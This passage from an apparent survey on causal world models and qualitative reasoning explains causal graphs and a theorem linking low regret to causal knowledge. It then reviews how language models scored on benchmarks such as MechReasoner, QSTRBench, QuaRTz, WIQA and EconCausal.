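The valve's confluence describes how the opening and the pressure affect the flow, but not why the operators choose a particular opening. We could add their habit to the model as another relation between pressure and opening, but the calculus would still have no general rule for working out from records which variables to hold fixed. Forbus's sole mechanism assumption rules out the problem in advance because it requires the model to include every process that could cause a change.

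Causal graphs provide such a rule. The graph here has arrows from pressure to opening, from pressure to flow and from opening to flow. The arrow from pressure to opening creates a second connection between opening and flow, which we can block by comparing only records with the same pressure. Clark and colleagues use this method to test simulators from the records of earlier runs when new runs would take too long. The method fails if the graph omits a common cause. It would also fail in this plant, because the operators always choose the same opening at a given pressure, so records with the same pressure never differ in opening.

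A tester who can run the network freely avoids confounding in the test itself, because they choose each input. Confounding is then a concern only for what the network learned and for the source of the expected answers.

Causal graphs also give a precise basis for the ordering test. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) uses causal Bayesian networks, in which each variable has a probability distribution that depends on its direct causes. Multiplying these distributions gives the probability of any complete state of the system. To predict what happens when someone sets a variable, we remove that variable's distribution from the product and keep the others. Setting the gauge removes only the gauge's distribution, so the flow does not change.

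A structural causal model also gives an equation for each variable in terms of its causes. If the equation for the flow is Q = A·P, it already determines the direction of each effect and the values at which the effect vanishes or changes sign. A qualitative model therefore adds no information to a complete structural model. But we can write a qualitative model without knowing the exact equation, and it still includes these facts, which a bare graph leaves out.

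The two approaches can also be combined. *Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World* (2025) uses a separate causal graph for each of several hidden world states, and rules for which graph applies when. These states are the causal counterpart of operating regions, and the boundaries between them would be natural places for transition tests.

### How much testing would be enough

Richens and Everitt proved a theorem about when good performance requires causal knowledge. They consider an agent that makes a decision to achieve high utility, such as profit or accuracy. Someone then intervenes in the environment, and the agent must decide again, knowing what has changed but without further training. Its regret is the amount by which its expected utility falls short of the best possible expected utility.

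According to the theorem, if an agent's regret is small for every intervention in a large class, we can reconstruct an approximate causal model of the environment from the agent's decisions alone. The model covers every variable that directly or indirectly affects the utility. It is exact when the regret is zero. When the regret is small, the errors in the model's probabilities are at most proportional to the regret, and the model may omit weak causal links. Conversely, an approximately correct causal model is enough to find decisions with low regret.

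The class consists of local interventions and their mixtures. A local intervention changes a variable by a fixed rule that does not depend on the other variables, for example by setting it to a constant, adding 2 to it, or switching true and false. A mixture applies one of several such interventions, chosen at random with fixed probabilities.

Mixtures let us recover numbers from choices. Suppose a variable X equals 1 with an unknown probability p and otherwise equals 0. The agent cannot see X and earns one point for guessing it correctly. If it guesses 1, we learn only that p is at least ½. Now suppose we leave X alone with probability q and otherwise set it to 0. X then equals 1 with probability qp, so as q increases, the best guess changes from 0 to 1 when qp = ½. If the agent changes its guess at q = 0.625, then p must be 0.8. If we allow the agent a regret of up to 0.05 points, it may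 switch slightly too early or too late, and our estimate of p will lie between about 0.76 and 0.84. The proof extends this idea to all the variables that affect the utility.

The theorem has several conditions:

- The decision must not affect the utility by changing the environment. Prediction satisfies this condition, because predicting a flow does not alter it, but operating a valve does not. Richens and Everitt expect that the theorem can be extended to such cases.
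- The best decision must depend on the state of the environment, or the agent could succeed without knowing anything about it.
- The variables must have finitely many values and include all common causes, and we must know how the utility depends on them.
- The theorem holds for "almost all" environments. The exceptions are finely balanced cases, such as a variable that affects how widely an outcome varies but never its average.

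*General agents contain world models* (2025) considers generalization to new goals instead of new environments. It shows that one can approximately reconstruct the environment from the decisions of an agent that handles enough goals well. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends that result to agents that act partly at random and cannot observe everything, and shows that a narrower range of abilities is sufficient.

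No finite set of sign tests could establish the condition in Richens and Everitt's theorem, because the agent must perform well under every mixture of interventions, and there are infinitely many. Sign tests also miss errors in magnitude. Suppose a network predicts A·P for forward flow and 2A·P for backward flow. It passes the sign, zero and reversal tests, and it is exact on any training data in which the flow never reverses. But it predicts twice the true backward flow, so an operator who relied on it to decide when to close a safety valve could make serious mistakes.

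Dividing the inputs at their landmarks gives a finite number of regions, but a network may need many tests in each one. The valve's opening is either zero or positive, and the pressure drop is negative, zero or positive, which gives six regions. For the real valve, one test of each effect in each region would be enough, because the sign is the same throughout. A network's sign can change within a region, so it might be right at P = −3 and wrong at P = −1. Testing many points in each region reduces the risk of missing such an error but doesn't remove it. If the network had the wrong sign at 5% or more of the points in a region, the chance that 60 randomly chosen points would all pass is less than one in twenty.

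Failures are easier to interpret in this respect. If the expected answer is correct and the response is clearly outside the tolerance, a single failed reversal test shows that the network's predictions do not follow the true law at that point.

An agent could meet all the conditions of the theorem without containing a causal world model, because the reconstruction uses only the agent's decisions. An unlimited table of those decisions, like the table of tic-tac-toe moves that Li and colleagues imagine, would yield the same reconstruction.

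## Language models scored against a qualitative simulator

In *MechReasoner*, Gusicuma and Freitas (2026) used a qualitative simulator to write and mark 1,120 questions for language models about electrical, mechanical and thermal devices. The simulator uses de Kleer and Brown's confluences, the sign equations that described the valve and the pressure regulator. Every question includes the device's confluences, so a language model can answer by reasoning from them without having learned a model of the device.

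### Interpretations and episodes

A device in MechReasoner consists of components such as masses, springs and resistors. Each component has one or more states, which correspond to operating regions. A spring, for example, can be under positive load, unloaded or under negative load. The components' current states determine which confluences apply. The simulator then finds every assignment of qualitative values to the variables that satisfies all of these confluences. Gusicuma and Freitas call each assignment an admissible interpretation.

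A valve illustrates the method, although none of their devices contains one. When the pressure drop is positive, the valve's confluence is ∂P + ∂A − ∂Q = 0. If the valve opens further, ∂A is plus. If the pressure drop stays the same, ∂P is zero, so ∂Q must be plus to balance ∂A, and there is one interpretation. If the pressure drop falls, ∂P is minus and can balance ∂A, so ∂Q can be minus, zero or plus, which gives three interpretations.

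A claim is possible if at least one interpretation supports it, and necessary if all of them do. So "the flow rises" is necessary in the first case but only possible in the second. An ambiguity test is a question for which the simulator finds conflicting interpretations.

The simulator describes change over time with a graph of episodes. Each episode assigns a state to every component and selects one admissible interpretation. An arrow joins two episodes if the device can go directly from the first to the second. As in QSIM, continuity limits which values a quantity can take next. Every change also needs a cause, and a feedback loop can only pass on a change that started elsewhere.

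### Where the devices come from

Twelve of the 18 devices are examples from the standard library of Modelica, a language in which engineers write numerical simulation models. The other six combine the same kinds of components. *Qualitative Reasoning with Modelica Models* (Klenk, de Kleer and colleagues, 2014) is the closest technical predecessor. It translates Modelica models into qualitative ones so that designers don't have to write a second model by hand. Like QSIM, its method is meant to predict every real behaviour.

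One example is a car that accelerates with the parking brake on. The torque on the wheel grows until it exceeds the brake's maximum static friction, which is 0.25 in the model's units. The brake's resistance then drops to 0.125 and the wheel starts to turn. In the numerical simulation, several changes happen at that instant, and the envisionment contains a matching sequence of states, from stuck to sliding forward.

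Translating the equations one at a time produces many spurious states, because a Modelica model contains only the equations that a numerical solver needs. Klenk and colleagues show this with a circuit in which B is the battery voltage and R₁, R₂, C and D are the voltages across two resistors, a capacitor and a diode. The model contains two equations:

R₁ = B − C and R₁ = B − R₂ − D.

Both equations allow C to be negative while the other four voltages are positive, if only signs are considered. But together they imply C = R₂ + D, so C must be positive if R₂ and D are. A numerical solver gets this right without being given this third equation, whereas a qualitative simulator needs it as a separate constraint. Klenk and colleagues added such equations, along with equal velocities for parts that move together and the known order of landmarks. The number of states fell from 85 to 37 for the brake,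 from 241 to 28 for a ladder of resistors and capacitors, and from 5,858 to 646 for an oscillating circuit.

Spurious states matter more in a benchmark than in a design tool because they can put errors in the answer key. One spurious episode could make an impossible event count as possible, or provide a false counterexample to a claim that is necessarily true.

Gusicuma and Freitas compared their qualitative simulator with 72 numerical runs covering all 18 devices. The runs produced 341 distinct scenarios, 186 of them combinations of component states and 155 changes from one state to another. None contradicted the simulator. Two needed checking because rounding had turned a tiny positive velocity into zero while the damping force, which is proportional to the velocity, stayed positive. The unrounded values fitted the model.

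This comparison can reveal a real behaviour that the simulator wrongly excludes, but not a spurious one that it wrongly allows, because a behaviour that never occurred in 72 runs might still occur in another. Gusicuma and Freitas acknowledge that the check can confirm a behaviour is possible only if it occurred in a run. The answer key is therefore most reliable as a statement of what follows from the rules in the prompt. A language model that used additional physics to reject a spurious behaviour would be marked wrong.

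### Six kinds of question

| Task family | What the language model has to work out | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| State consistency | which combinations of component states have at least one admissible interpretation | a list for each of several cases |
| Plausibility | whether some path through the episode graph fits a short story about the device | 32 labels, one per story |
| Necessity | whether a claim about what happens next holds for every relevant arrow in a graph printed in the prompt | four labels, one per claim |
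| Episode-graph transitions | which components can change state within the next step or two, and how | a list of changes |
| Functional recovery | whether each repair always brings the device to its goal in time without an unsafe episode | one of three labels per repair |
| Trace faithfulness | how many steps in a set of derivations do not follow from the law they cite | one number |

Trace faithfulness is the easiest family to follow by hand. The example below is a simplified part of an item about two masses that exchange heat through a conductor, with the usual laws of heat conduction written out. Q is the heat flow from left to right, a and b are the heat entering the conductor at its left and right ends, G is its conductance, and D is the left temperature minus the right temperature. The heat flowing into an attached thermometer is t.

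- Law 1: a − Q = 0
- Law 2: b + Q = 0
- Law 3: Q − G·D = 0
- Law 4: t = 0

At the start we know that G is plus and a is minus, so heat is flowing from right to left. The other signs are unknown. The task is to count the unfaithful steps in this derivation:

| Step | Conclusion | Law cited | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Q is minus | 1 | yes |
| 2 | b is plus | 4 | no |
| 3 | D is minus or zero | 3 | no |

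In step 1, a is minus, so −Q must be plus and Q must be minus. The conclusion of step 2 is true, but it follows from law 2, and b does not appear in the thermometer's law. In step 3, Q is minus, so −G·D must be plus and D must be minus. If D were zero, the law would contain a minus and a zero, which do not balance. The step fails to rule out a heat flow between equal temperatures, which is the mistake a zero test is meant to catch. The answer is 2.

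Each real item contains 22 to 44 derivations, and each derivation has six steps, so a language model has to judge 132 to 264 steps and return a single number.

### Results

Gusicuma and Freitas gave the questions to nine language models. The strongest was OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and the others included OpenAI's older reasoning model o3 and several smaller models with freely available weights. Each model answered each question once, without tools. Where a model had a setting for reasoning effort, Gusicuma and Freitas set it to low, and they limited every answer to at most 20,000 tokens (word fragments). An answer scored only if every part was correct.

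GPT-5.5 answered 60.9% of the questions correctly, o3 32.2%, DeepSeek-R1 16.9% and gpt-oss-20b 11.3%. The other five models scored below 6%. Some of the weaker models often failed to return a usable answer. Qwen3-30B gave no usable answer to 441 of the 1,120 questions, compared with eight for GPT-5.5.

The next table gives the results by family. "Parts correct" gives credit for each correct label or list entry, and the last column shows the same score for always giving one fixed answer, such as "necessary".

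| Task family | Questions | o3, fully correct | GPT-5.5, fully correct | GPT-5.5, parts correct | Fixed answer, parts correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State consistency | 212 | 25.9% | 79.7% | 98.4% | 67.5% |
| Episode-graph transitions | 100 | 57.0% | 78.0% | 88.3% | 0% |
| Trace faithfulness | 224 | 43.3% | 75.4% | 75.4% | 4.5% |
| Functional recovery | 288 | 46.9% | 62.5% | 87.3% | 37.0% |
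| Plausibility | 136 | 5.1% | 36.0% | 89.2% | 50.0% |
| Necessity | 160 | 6.2% | 23.1% | 65.6% | 50.0% |

GPT-5.5's two lowest scores have different explanations. On the plausibility questions, it labelled 89.2% of the stories correctly, but each question contains 32 stories, and exact scoring marks the whole answer wrong if one label is wrong. The score therefore makes its performance look much worse than it was.

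Each necessity question has four claims to label, two necessary and two not, which can appear in six different orders. If those orders are equally common, a model that always answers with the same one will get about 17% of the questions fully right. GPT-5.5 scored 23.1%, with a 95% confidence interval from 12.8% to 34.8%, so it is not clearly better than such a model. Qwen3-Coder-30B and Llama-3.3-70B scored 18.1% and 15.6% on necessity, well above o3, although neither got much more than 10% on any other family. GPT-5.5 did beat chance on individual labels, getting about two thirds right, with an interval from 59.5% to 72.0% against 50% for chance.

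Necessity questions require little physics, because the prompt already contains the episode graph. The model only has to look for an arrow that starts from the stated facts and leads somewhere the claim excludes. But the graph can be large. One printed example has 64 arrows and 58 variables, and another has 3,888 arrows. Missing a single counterexample is enough to make the model answer "necessary" when the correct answer is "not necessary". GPT-5.5's weakest result may reflect difficulty with exhaustive search more than a poor understanding of devices.

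Gusicuma and Freitas also sorted the questions in each family into four groups of roughly equal size by complexity, measured for example by the number of derivation steps or reachable arrows. GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 76.1% in the simplest group to 38.0% in the most complex, and it was lower in the most complex group than in the simplest in all six families. For the nine models together, accuracy fell from 23.7% to 8.7%.

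More complex questions also tend to have longer prompts and answers, and the longest prompt has almost 74,000 tokens. In a statistical analysis of all nine models, the odds of a correct answer fell by 56% with each step up in complexity, or by 38% after adjustment for prompt and answer length. Length therefore seems to explain only part of the decline. Gusicuma and Freitas call this analysis exploratory and do not claim that complexity causes the errors. Their measure mostly counts how much a question contains, so a model with a small, constant chance of error per step would also do worse on more complex questions.

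### Reasoning from a supplied model

A conventional program solved all 1,120 questions from the same prompts by turning each text back into confluences and running the qualitative solver on them. Its perfect score shows that the prompts contain everything needed to reach the expected answers, but does not independently confirm the answer key, because the program uses the same solver as the benchmark. The ban on tools prevents a language model from trying to write and run such a program itself.

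The program has not learned anything about heat or springs, so a high score does not require a learned causal world model. Gusicuma and Freitas write that success would not establish mechanistic computation inside the network. A low score also does not show that a language model lacks a causal world model, because the language model might reliably predict that heat flows from the hotter mass to the colder one and still miscount the faulty steps among 264.

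MechReasoner measures only whether a language model can draw the right conclusions from a written causal model. That ability is useful in itself, for example to an engineer who gives a language model the specification of a device. Using a learned causal model also requires it, because a network that had learned every dependency in a device would still have to combine them to predict what the device will do.

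Few of the questions involve interventions. Functional recovery comes closest, since a repair is an action on the device, but the prompt lists the possible results of each repair. The language model only has to work out what happens after those results. The benchmark also does not group its questions into sign, zero and reversal tests for the same pair of variables, although its simulator could generate such groups, for example for the effect of the conductor's conductance on the heat flow.

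The scores also understate what language models can now do. GPT-5.5 ran at low reasoning effort, and OpenAI has since released stronger models. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra scored six points above its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a general index of ability. By November the top three models on the index were GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Neon (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). Gusicuma and Freitas tested none of these, and we cannot infer from a general index how they would do on confluences.

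### Relations in space and time

Cohn and Blackwell (2026), in *QSTRBench*, tested 32 language models on another branch of qualitative reasoning, which deals with relations such as "before", "inside" and "north of". A calculus in this sense is a fixed set of relations with rules for combining them. The benchmark covers nine calculi and has 1,806 questions of three kinds:

- Composition: if x is before y and y is before z, how can x and z be related?
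- Converse: if x is inside y, how is y related to x?
- Conceptual neighbours: if x and y move or change shape continuously, which relation can come next?

The simplest calculus, the point algebra, has only the relations "earlier", "same time" and "later". Its composition rules are equivalent to the addition table for signs. If x is earlier than y, then x − y is negative, and x − z is the sum of x − y and y − z. The sum of two negative differences is negative, so "earlier" combined with "earlier" gives "earlier". The sum of a negative and a positive difference can be negative, zero or positive, so "earlier" combined with "later" allows all three relations. Continuity similarly determines which relations are conceptual neighbours. Two separate regions have to touch before they can overlap, just as a quantity has to pass through zero to change sign.

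The best model, GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort, answered about 92% of the questions correctly, and every model did better than guessing. About half of the models answered all 15 point algebra questions correctly. The hardest calculus was RCC-22, which has 22 relations between regions that may have hollows. GPT-5.2 averaged 78% on the RCC-22 questions, but answered only 67% of them correctly in all three repetitions. Existing symbolic solvers would answer every question in the benchmark correctly.

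Most models omitted possible relations from their composition answers more often than they included impossible ones. Omitting a possible relation makes an open question appear more settled than it is, which is the error an ambiguity test is meant to detect. Five of the six best models more often included impossible relations.

The amount of reasoning made a large difference. GPT-5.1 averaged only 24 tokens per question and scored 22%, while the older GPT-5 averaged 4,149 and scored 90%. This is one reason to be cautious about MechReasoner's low-effort results, although GPT-5.2 gained only three percentage points when Cohn and Blackwell raised its effort from the default to high.

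They also tested whether models were reasoning or remembering, using OpenAI's o1 and RCC-8, a well-known calculus with eight relations between regions. When they deleted the definitions of the relations from the prompt, o1 still got 81% of the questions right, so it must have known much of the calculus from its training data. When they kept the definitions but swapped the names, so that the name for "equal" now meant "touching", it scored 80%, so it could follow the definitions even where they conflicted with what it had learned. When the prompt instead defined the relations by simple text diagrams with invented names, it did much worse, scoring 53%.

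The wording of a calculus also affected the answers. RCC-8 and another calculus in the benchmark have equivalent composition rules but define their relations differently. In the second calculus, GPT-5.2 got two compositions wrong in one of three attempts, but it always solved the same two in RCC-8.

QSTRBench tests whether a model can work out which possibilities remain open, but it hardly touches on causes. One event can come before another without causing it, and the benchmark has no questions about what would happen if someone changed something. Its experiment with deleted and swapped definitions would still be useful for causal questions. If Gusicuma and Freitas removed the laws from their prompts and kept only the description of the device, a language model would have to rely on what it had learned about conductors and springs. If they instead altered a law so that heat flowed from cold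 to hot, the answers would show whether the model was following the prompt or its memory of real conductors.

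## Language models asked for the direction of an effect

Gusicuma and Freitas included all the laws a language model needed in each MechReasoner question. When a question leaves out the laws, the model has to rely on what it already knows or can work out from a description. Researchers have been collecting questions that leave out the laws since 2018. Models answer them well when an effect has its usual direction, but much less well when circumstances reverse it.

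### Three early datasets

*QuaRel* (Tafjord, Clark and colleagues, 2018) presents 2,771 short story questions with two answers each. In one, Alan's toy car rolls further on a wood floor than on a thick carpet, and the reader must choose which surface has more resistance. The paper uses Forbus's qualitative proportionalities, such as "if friction goes up, speed goes down", to represent the necessary knowledge. Each question compares two situations, or "worlds". *LLM-Augmented Symbolic NLU System for More Reliable Continuous Causal Statement Interpretation* (Lian and Forbus, 2025) connects this format to Weld's comparative analysis, but cautions that the division into two worlds fails when a question involves more objects or quantities.

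Replacing "more" with "less" can flip the answer to a QuaRel question, so knowing which words tend to occur together is not enough. A program based on word association scored 50.5%, about the same as guessing. The best system, which translated each story into a logical form and then applied a few rules, scored 68.7%. A person scored 96.4% on a separate part of the dataset. An earlier version of the system scored 56.1%, and about 70% of its errors came from mixing up the two situations being compared. Much of the difficulty was therefore in reading the story rather than in knowing about friction.

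QuaRel is also narrow, with a knowledge base of 25 relations among 19 properties, according to *A Generate-Validate Approach to Answering Questions about Qualitative Relationships* (2019). *QuaRTz* (Tafjord, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) removed this limit by starting from 400 general sentences, such as "More pollutants mean poorer air quality." Crowd workers turned these into 3,864 questions about particular situations. Half of the questions are "flipped" versions of the others. For example, a question about whether more rain makes land wetter or drier is flipped by changing "more rain" to "less rain."

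A version of the language model BERT trained on general science questions scored 76.0% on the original questions and 33.2% on the flipped ones. The second score is worse than guessing, probably because the model matched "more" in the question with "more" in the answer. Training on equal numbers of both kinds mostly removed the gap. The best model scored 73.7% overall, compared with 95.0% for people. A similar model that never saw the general sentences still scored 68.8%, so it could answer many questions from what it had learned in training.

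Flipping a question is a weaker check than a reversal test. More rain makes land wetter and less rain makes it drier, but the effect of rain on wetness is positive in both cases, whereas in a reversal test the effect changes sign. A model with one fixed rule for each pair of quantities could answer every flipped question correctly.

*WIQA* (Tandon, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2019) added a "no effect" option. Its 40,695 questions concern 379 paragraphs about processes such as beach erosion. Crowd workers drew graphs of how one change influences another, and the correct answer for a chain of influences is the product of the signs along it. For example, if the wind stops, the waves get smaller and the beach erodes less, while more wildfires have no effect on the erosion.

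BERT scored 73.8% on WIQA and people scored 96.3%. BERT did best on the "no effect" questions, but these are a weak test of whether a model can recognize a zero effect. Tandon and colleagues made them by borrowing changes from paragraphs on other topics, so a model can often answer correctly by noticing that two topics, such as wildfires and beaches, are unrelated. Even without the paragraph, BERT answered 84.2% of them correctly. It is harder to judge how opening a valve between equal pressures affects flow, because valves and flow are closely related even though the effect here is zero.

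Some of the other questions were easy for a similar reason. On questions about changes mentioned in the paragraph, BERT got 79.7% right, while a rule that only checked whether the cause and the effect both had "more" words or both had "less" words got 76.3%. BERT also often predicted that X increases Y and that Y increases Z, but not that X increases Z. This suggests that it was not deriving its answers from a single model of the process.

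It is unclear how the strongest current models would score on these datasets. *Relational Gating for "What If" Reasoning* (Zheng and Kordjamshidi, 2021) reported the best WIQA result at the time. *Reliable Natural Language Understanding with Large Language Models and Answer Set Programming* (2023) reported that adding a logic program to a language model improved its accuracy on QuaRel. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) still used QuaRTz to test reasoning models. But the questions have been public for years, so newer models may have seen them in training.

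A low WIQA score can also reflect bad questions. One question about a shortage of DNA is worded "how will it affect hurting the DNA to replicate properly?" *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Causal Reasoning* (2025) describes many WIQA questions as ambiguous or ungrammatical, and has a language model rewrite 212 of them before using them.

### Findings that reverse in another setting

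*EconCausal* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, first posted in October 2025 and since revised) came closer to testing reversals. The benchmark contains 10,490 treatment–outcome pairs from 2,595 papers in leading economics and finance journals. Each pair has a short description of the setting and a label for the result that the study reported: positive, negative, no significant effect, or mixed. Language models extracted and filtered the pairs. Three economists checked a sample and approved 86.6% of the pairs in it that had passed the filter.

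In the part of the benchmark closest to a reversal test, a model is given a finding from one study and has to predict the result of another. For example, it might be given the effect of a higher subsidy on insurance take-up in a field experiment in China's Jiangxi province, and have to predict the effect of higher subsidies on an insurance exchange called CommCare. The reported signs differ in 124 of the 415 such pairs of studies, and in 50 of those 124, one effect is positive and the other negative.

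Lee and colleagues tested 19 models, which averaged 74.75% over all 415 pairs. Always copying the sign of the first study would score 70.12%, so the overall average is not very informative. The next table separates the pairs by whether the two studies agree, and includes results for when the models were shown no other finding or an unrelated one.

| What the model saw besides the target setting | Same sign (291 pairs) | Different sign (124 pairs) |
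|---|---|---|
| nothing | 83.32% | 55.81% |
| an unrelated finding | 79.42% | 51.83% |
| the related finding | 87.74% | 44.27% |

The related finding raised accuracy when the signs matched and lowered it by 11.54 percentage points when they differed. An unrelated finding lowered accuracy by about four points, so the distraction of extra material explains only part of this loss. For the 50 pairs with opposite signs, the related finding lowered accuracy by 17.26 points. Across all 124 pairs with different signs, it raised the share of answers that wrongly repeated the first study's sign from about 28% to 44%.

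But the difference between 87.74% and 44.27% overstates how much models rely on the example, because the second group was much harder even without it. In 74 of that group's 124 pairs, at least one study reported a mixed result or no significant effect, and models rarely predict these results correctly.

The models often copied the example, but not always. On the pairs with different signs, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest at 80.6% (95% confidence interval 72.5% to 88.1%), Claude Opus 4.6 came second with 66.1%, and Qwen3 8B came last with 13.7%.

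Lee and colleagues also showed models false findings. They presented each pair of studies three times, changing only the sign reported for the first study, which was a different wrong sign each time. In 48.8% of cases, the model's answer changed across the three versions. This is direct evidence that the displayed sign influences the prediction. That influence may be reasonable, because the models were not told that the findings were false, and a result from a similar study is normally relevant.

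None of these comparisons is a full reversal test. For the valve, the tester knows that the pressure drop controls the sign and can change the pressure drop alone. Two economic studies may differ in country, decade, population and method, and often nobody knows which difference reversed the result. A model could represent the relevant economics correctly and still lack the information required to predict the sign. When Lee and colleagues raised the limit on descriptions from 100 to 300 words, average accuracy increased by only 0.66 points.

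A small comparison with human experts also suggests that the questions are hard to answer from the descriptions alone. Three economists each answered ten questions per task:

| Task | Economists | Commercial models, same questions |
|---|---|---|
| Economics study, no example | 35.6% | 55.8% |
| Finance study, no example | 70.0% | 91.7% |
| Related finding shown | 70.0% | 68.9% |
| Related finding shown, signs differ | 47.2% | 36.3% |
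| Related finding shown with a false sign | 23.3% | 50.3% |

The economists did better than the models where the two studies disagreed, but worse on economics and finance questions asked without an example. With so few people and questions, these differences could easily be due to chance. The result in the last row could also reflect memory rather than better reasoning, because an economist who remembers the target study's result is harder to mislead than one who has never read it.

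### When "no effect" means "not significant"

Some studies in EconCausal also resemble zero tests because they reported no significant effect. On these, the models' accuracy averaged only 19.16%, compared with 77.58% for positive effects and 64.02% for negative ones. The models usually predicted an effect where the study had not found one.

A result that is not significant does not show that the true effect is zero. Suppose a study estimates that a training programme raises wages by 2%, with a standard error of 1.5 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.9% to 4.9%. The interval includes zero, so the label is "no significant effect", but it also includes a rise of 4%. Suppose a second study, with four times as many people, finds the same 2%. Its standard error is about 0.75 points and its interval runs from about 0.5% to 3.5%, so the label becomes "positive" even though the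 programme's effect is the same.

To predict the label, a model therefore has to judge how precise the study was, as well as how the treatment works. A model that answers "positive" in the first case may be right about the programme and still be marked wrong. A proper zero test requires studies whose whole interval lies close to zero, but EconCausal does not record intervals or effect sizes, so one cannot pick those studies out.

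The low score still shows that models rarely predict an inconclusive result. In a related check, Lee and colleagues removed the description of the setting and added "unknown" as an option. GPT-4o chose it for only 6.8% of the economics questions and 9.4% of the finance questions. This resembles an ambiguity test, but the check does not include a proof that the answer is undetermined. Some treatments have the same effect in almost every setting, and for those a definite answer is reasonable.

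### Remembering the study

A model might also predict a study's result because it has read the study. To check for this, Lee and colleagues gave models 68 descriptions of settings, treatments and outcomes and asked which paper each one came from. An answer counted as correct only if the title, the journal and at least one author were right. They also built 101 new pairs of studies in which the target paper appeared after August 2025, so models were less likely to have seen it.

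The five models that identified the most papers were also the five that did best where the two studies' signs differed:

| Model | Papers identified | Accuracy, signs differ | Accuracy, all original pairs | Accuracy, newer papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.9% | 80.6% | 90.6% | 82.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58.8% | 62.1% | 86.3% | 79.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.1% | 58.1% | 77.6% | 72.3% |
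| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.5% | 66.1% | 79.3% | 84.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.1% | 61.3% | 80.2% | 71.3% |
| Average of the other 14 | 3.2% | 36.6% | 71.9% | 70.2% |

This pattern is consistent with the best models remembering results, but does not prove it, since a stronger model may both remember more and reason better. Lee and colleagues found no reliable link within each model between identifying a paper and predicting its result. This check has little power for Gemini 3.1 Pro because it identified all but about 15 of the 68 papers. A model can also remember a finding without its source.

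The newer papers provide better evidence of inference. The top five models lost five points on average, and the other 14 lost less than two. Gemini 3.1 Pro still scored 82.2%, which would be hard to explain by memory of the target papers alone. But the new pairs may be easier or harder for other reasons, and there are no separate results for pairs whose signs differ. We therefore don't know how much of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 80.6% comes from recognising that a finding does not carry over.

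### Physics with different laws

One way to reduce the role of memory is to test models on worlds with different laws of physics. Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, gave Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 10 to 12 everyday observations from an imaginary or historical world. Each model had to find rules that explained the observations, rewrite the rules in a form someone else could apply, and use them to predict new situations. Each step ran in a new session where the model saw only its own earlier answers. Two language models marked the answers, and a person settled their disagreements. Each tested model made five attempts per world.

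In the first world, force equals mass times velocity (F = mv) instead of mass times acceleration (F = ma). A sign test would hardly distinguish this law from the real one, because a harder push makes a block go faster under both. But when the push drops to zero on a frictionless surface, a real block keeps moving, while a block in the F = mv world stops at once. The observations showed this difference, and all 45 numerical predictions had both the right direction and the right ratio.

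Correct predictions did not always come from correct rules. According to Zhang, Gemini 3.1 Pro brought F = ma back into its first set of rules in four of five attempts, but it passed the prediction step in four of the five. Checking only the predictions would have missed most of these mistakes.

In the second imaginary world, Decay World, every measurable quantity of a closed system, such as the swing of a pendulum or the temperature of a sealed cup, shrinks by 1% a second. None of the 60 numerical predictions had the wrong direction, but 23 had the wrong ratio. The model's most common error was to assume that the system's energy was shrinking by 1% a second and calculate the other quantities from that.

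The mistake is easy to reproduce with a block on a spring. If the block first swings 20 cm to each side and this distance shrinks by 1% a second, it will swing about 7.3 cm to each side after 100 seconds. If the energy, which is proportional to the square of the distance, shrinks by 1% a second instead, it will swing about 12.1 cm. Both calculations predict a smaller swing than at the start, so the error appears only in the size of the predicted swing.

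Zhang concludes that the models judge the direction of an effect well, but that their calculations fail when one rule has to cover several areas of physics. The evidence that they judge direction well is weak, because everything in Decay World shrinks. A program that always answered "decreases" would also make no mistakes about direction.

Zhang's third world shows that questions with few numbers can still be difficult. This world follows Aristotle's mechanics, in which heavier things fall faster and a cart stops when nobody pushes it. Models failed the prediction step in six of the 15 attempts. Gemini 3.1 Pro twice predicted that an arrow would drop straight down on leaving the bow, although a correct set of rules had to explain why arrows keep flying. Claude Opus 4.7 predicted how a feather would fall in a vacuum, even though Aristotle's physics does not allow a vacuum. Some failures were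 due to wording, because mentioning a modern idea counted against the model even if it rejected the idea.

Working out the direction of a described change is much easier than designing experiments to discover what causes it. In *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann and Smith, 2026), eleven models ran their own experiments in 22 simulated worlds with altered laws of motion, then had to explain each law and write it as a program. The strongest models passed in only half of the worlds, and they consistently failed where something hidden, such as an invisible kind of particle, affected the motion.

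### Is direction too easy a test?

The results of Decay World and EconCausal are compatible, although the first seems to show that models can reliably predict the direction of an effect and the second that they cannot. The usual direction is always right in Decay World but often wrong in EconCausal's 124 difficult pairs. A question about direction is easy if a fixed association gives the correct answer, and harder if the model has to detect that circumstances have reversed the effect.

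The studies also differ in how much information they give the model. Zhang's observations are enough to work out the rule, but the descriptions in EconCausal may not be enough to determine the answer. Its low scores may therefore reflect both a tendency to copy the example and questions that nobody could answer reliably. Neither study isolates a model's ability to change the predicted sign of an effect when a known condition changes.

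A small change to Decay World would do this. Suppose that every quantity moved towards 10, closing 1% of the remaining gap each second. A quantity at 15 would fall, one at 5 would rise, and one at 10 would stay the same. A model that always answered "decreases" would be right only about the first. Because the law is invented, the model could not have read the answers, but the observations would reveal the value 10 and so give it enough information to work them out. Zhang did not run this test, which is derived here from the theory of signs and landmarks.

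### Pulleys that matter and pulleys that do not

To predict the direction of an effect, a model also has to know which parts of a system matter. Robertson and Wolff (2025), in *LLM world models are mental*, tested this with pulleys. A pulley system's mechanical advantage is the factor by which it reduces the force needed to lift a weight. Some pulleys only redirect the rope, so adding one of these leaves the advantage unchanged.

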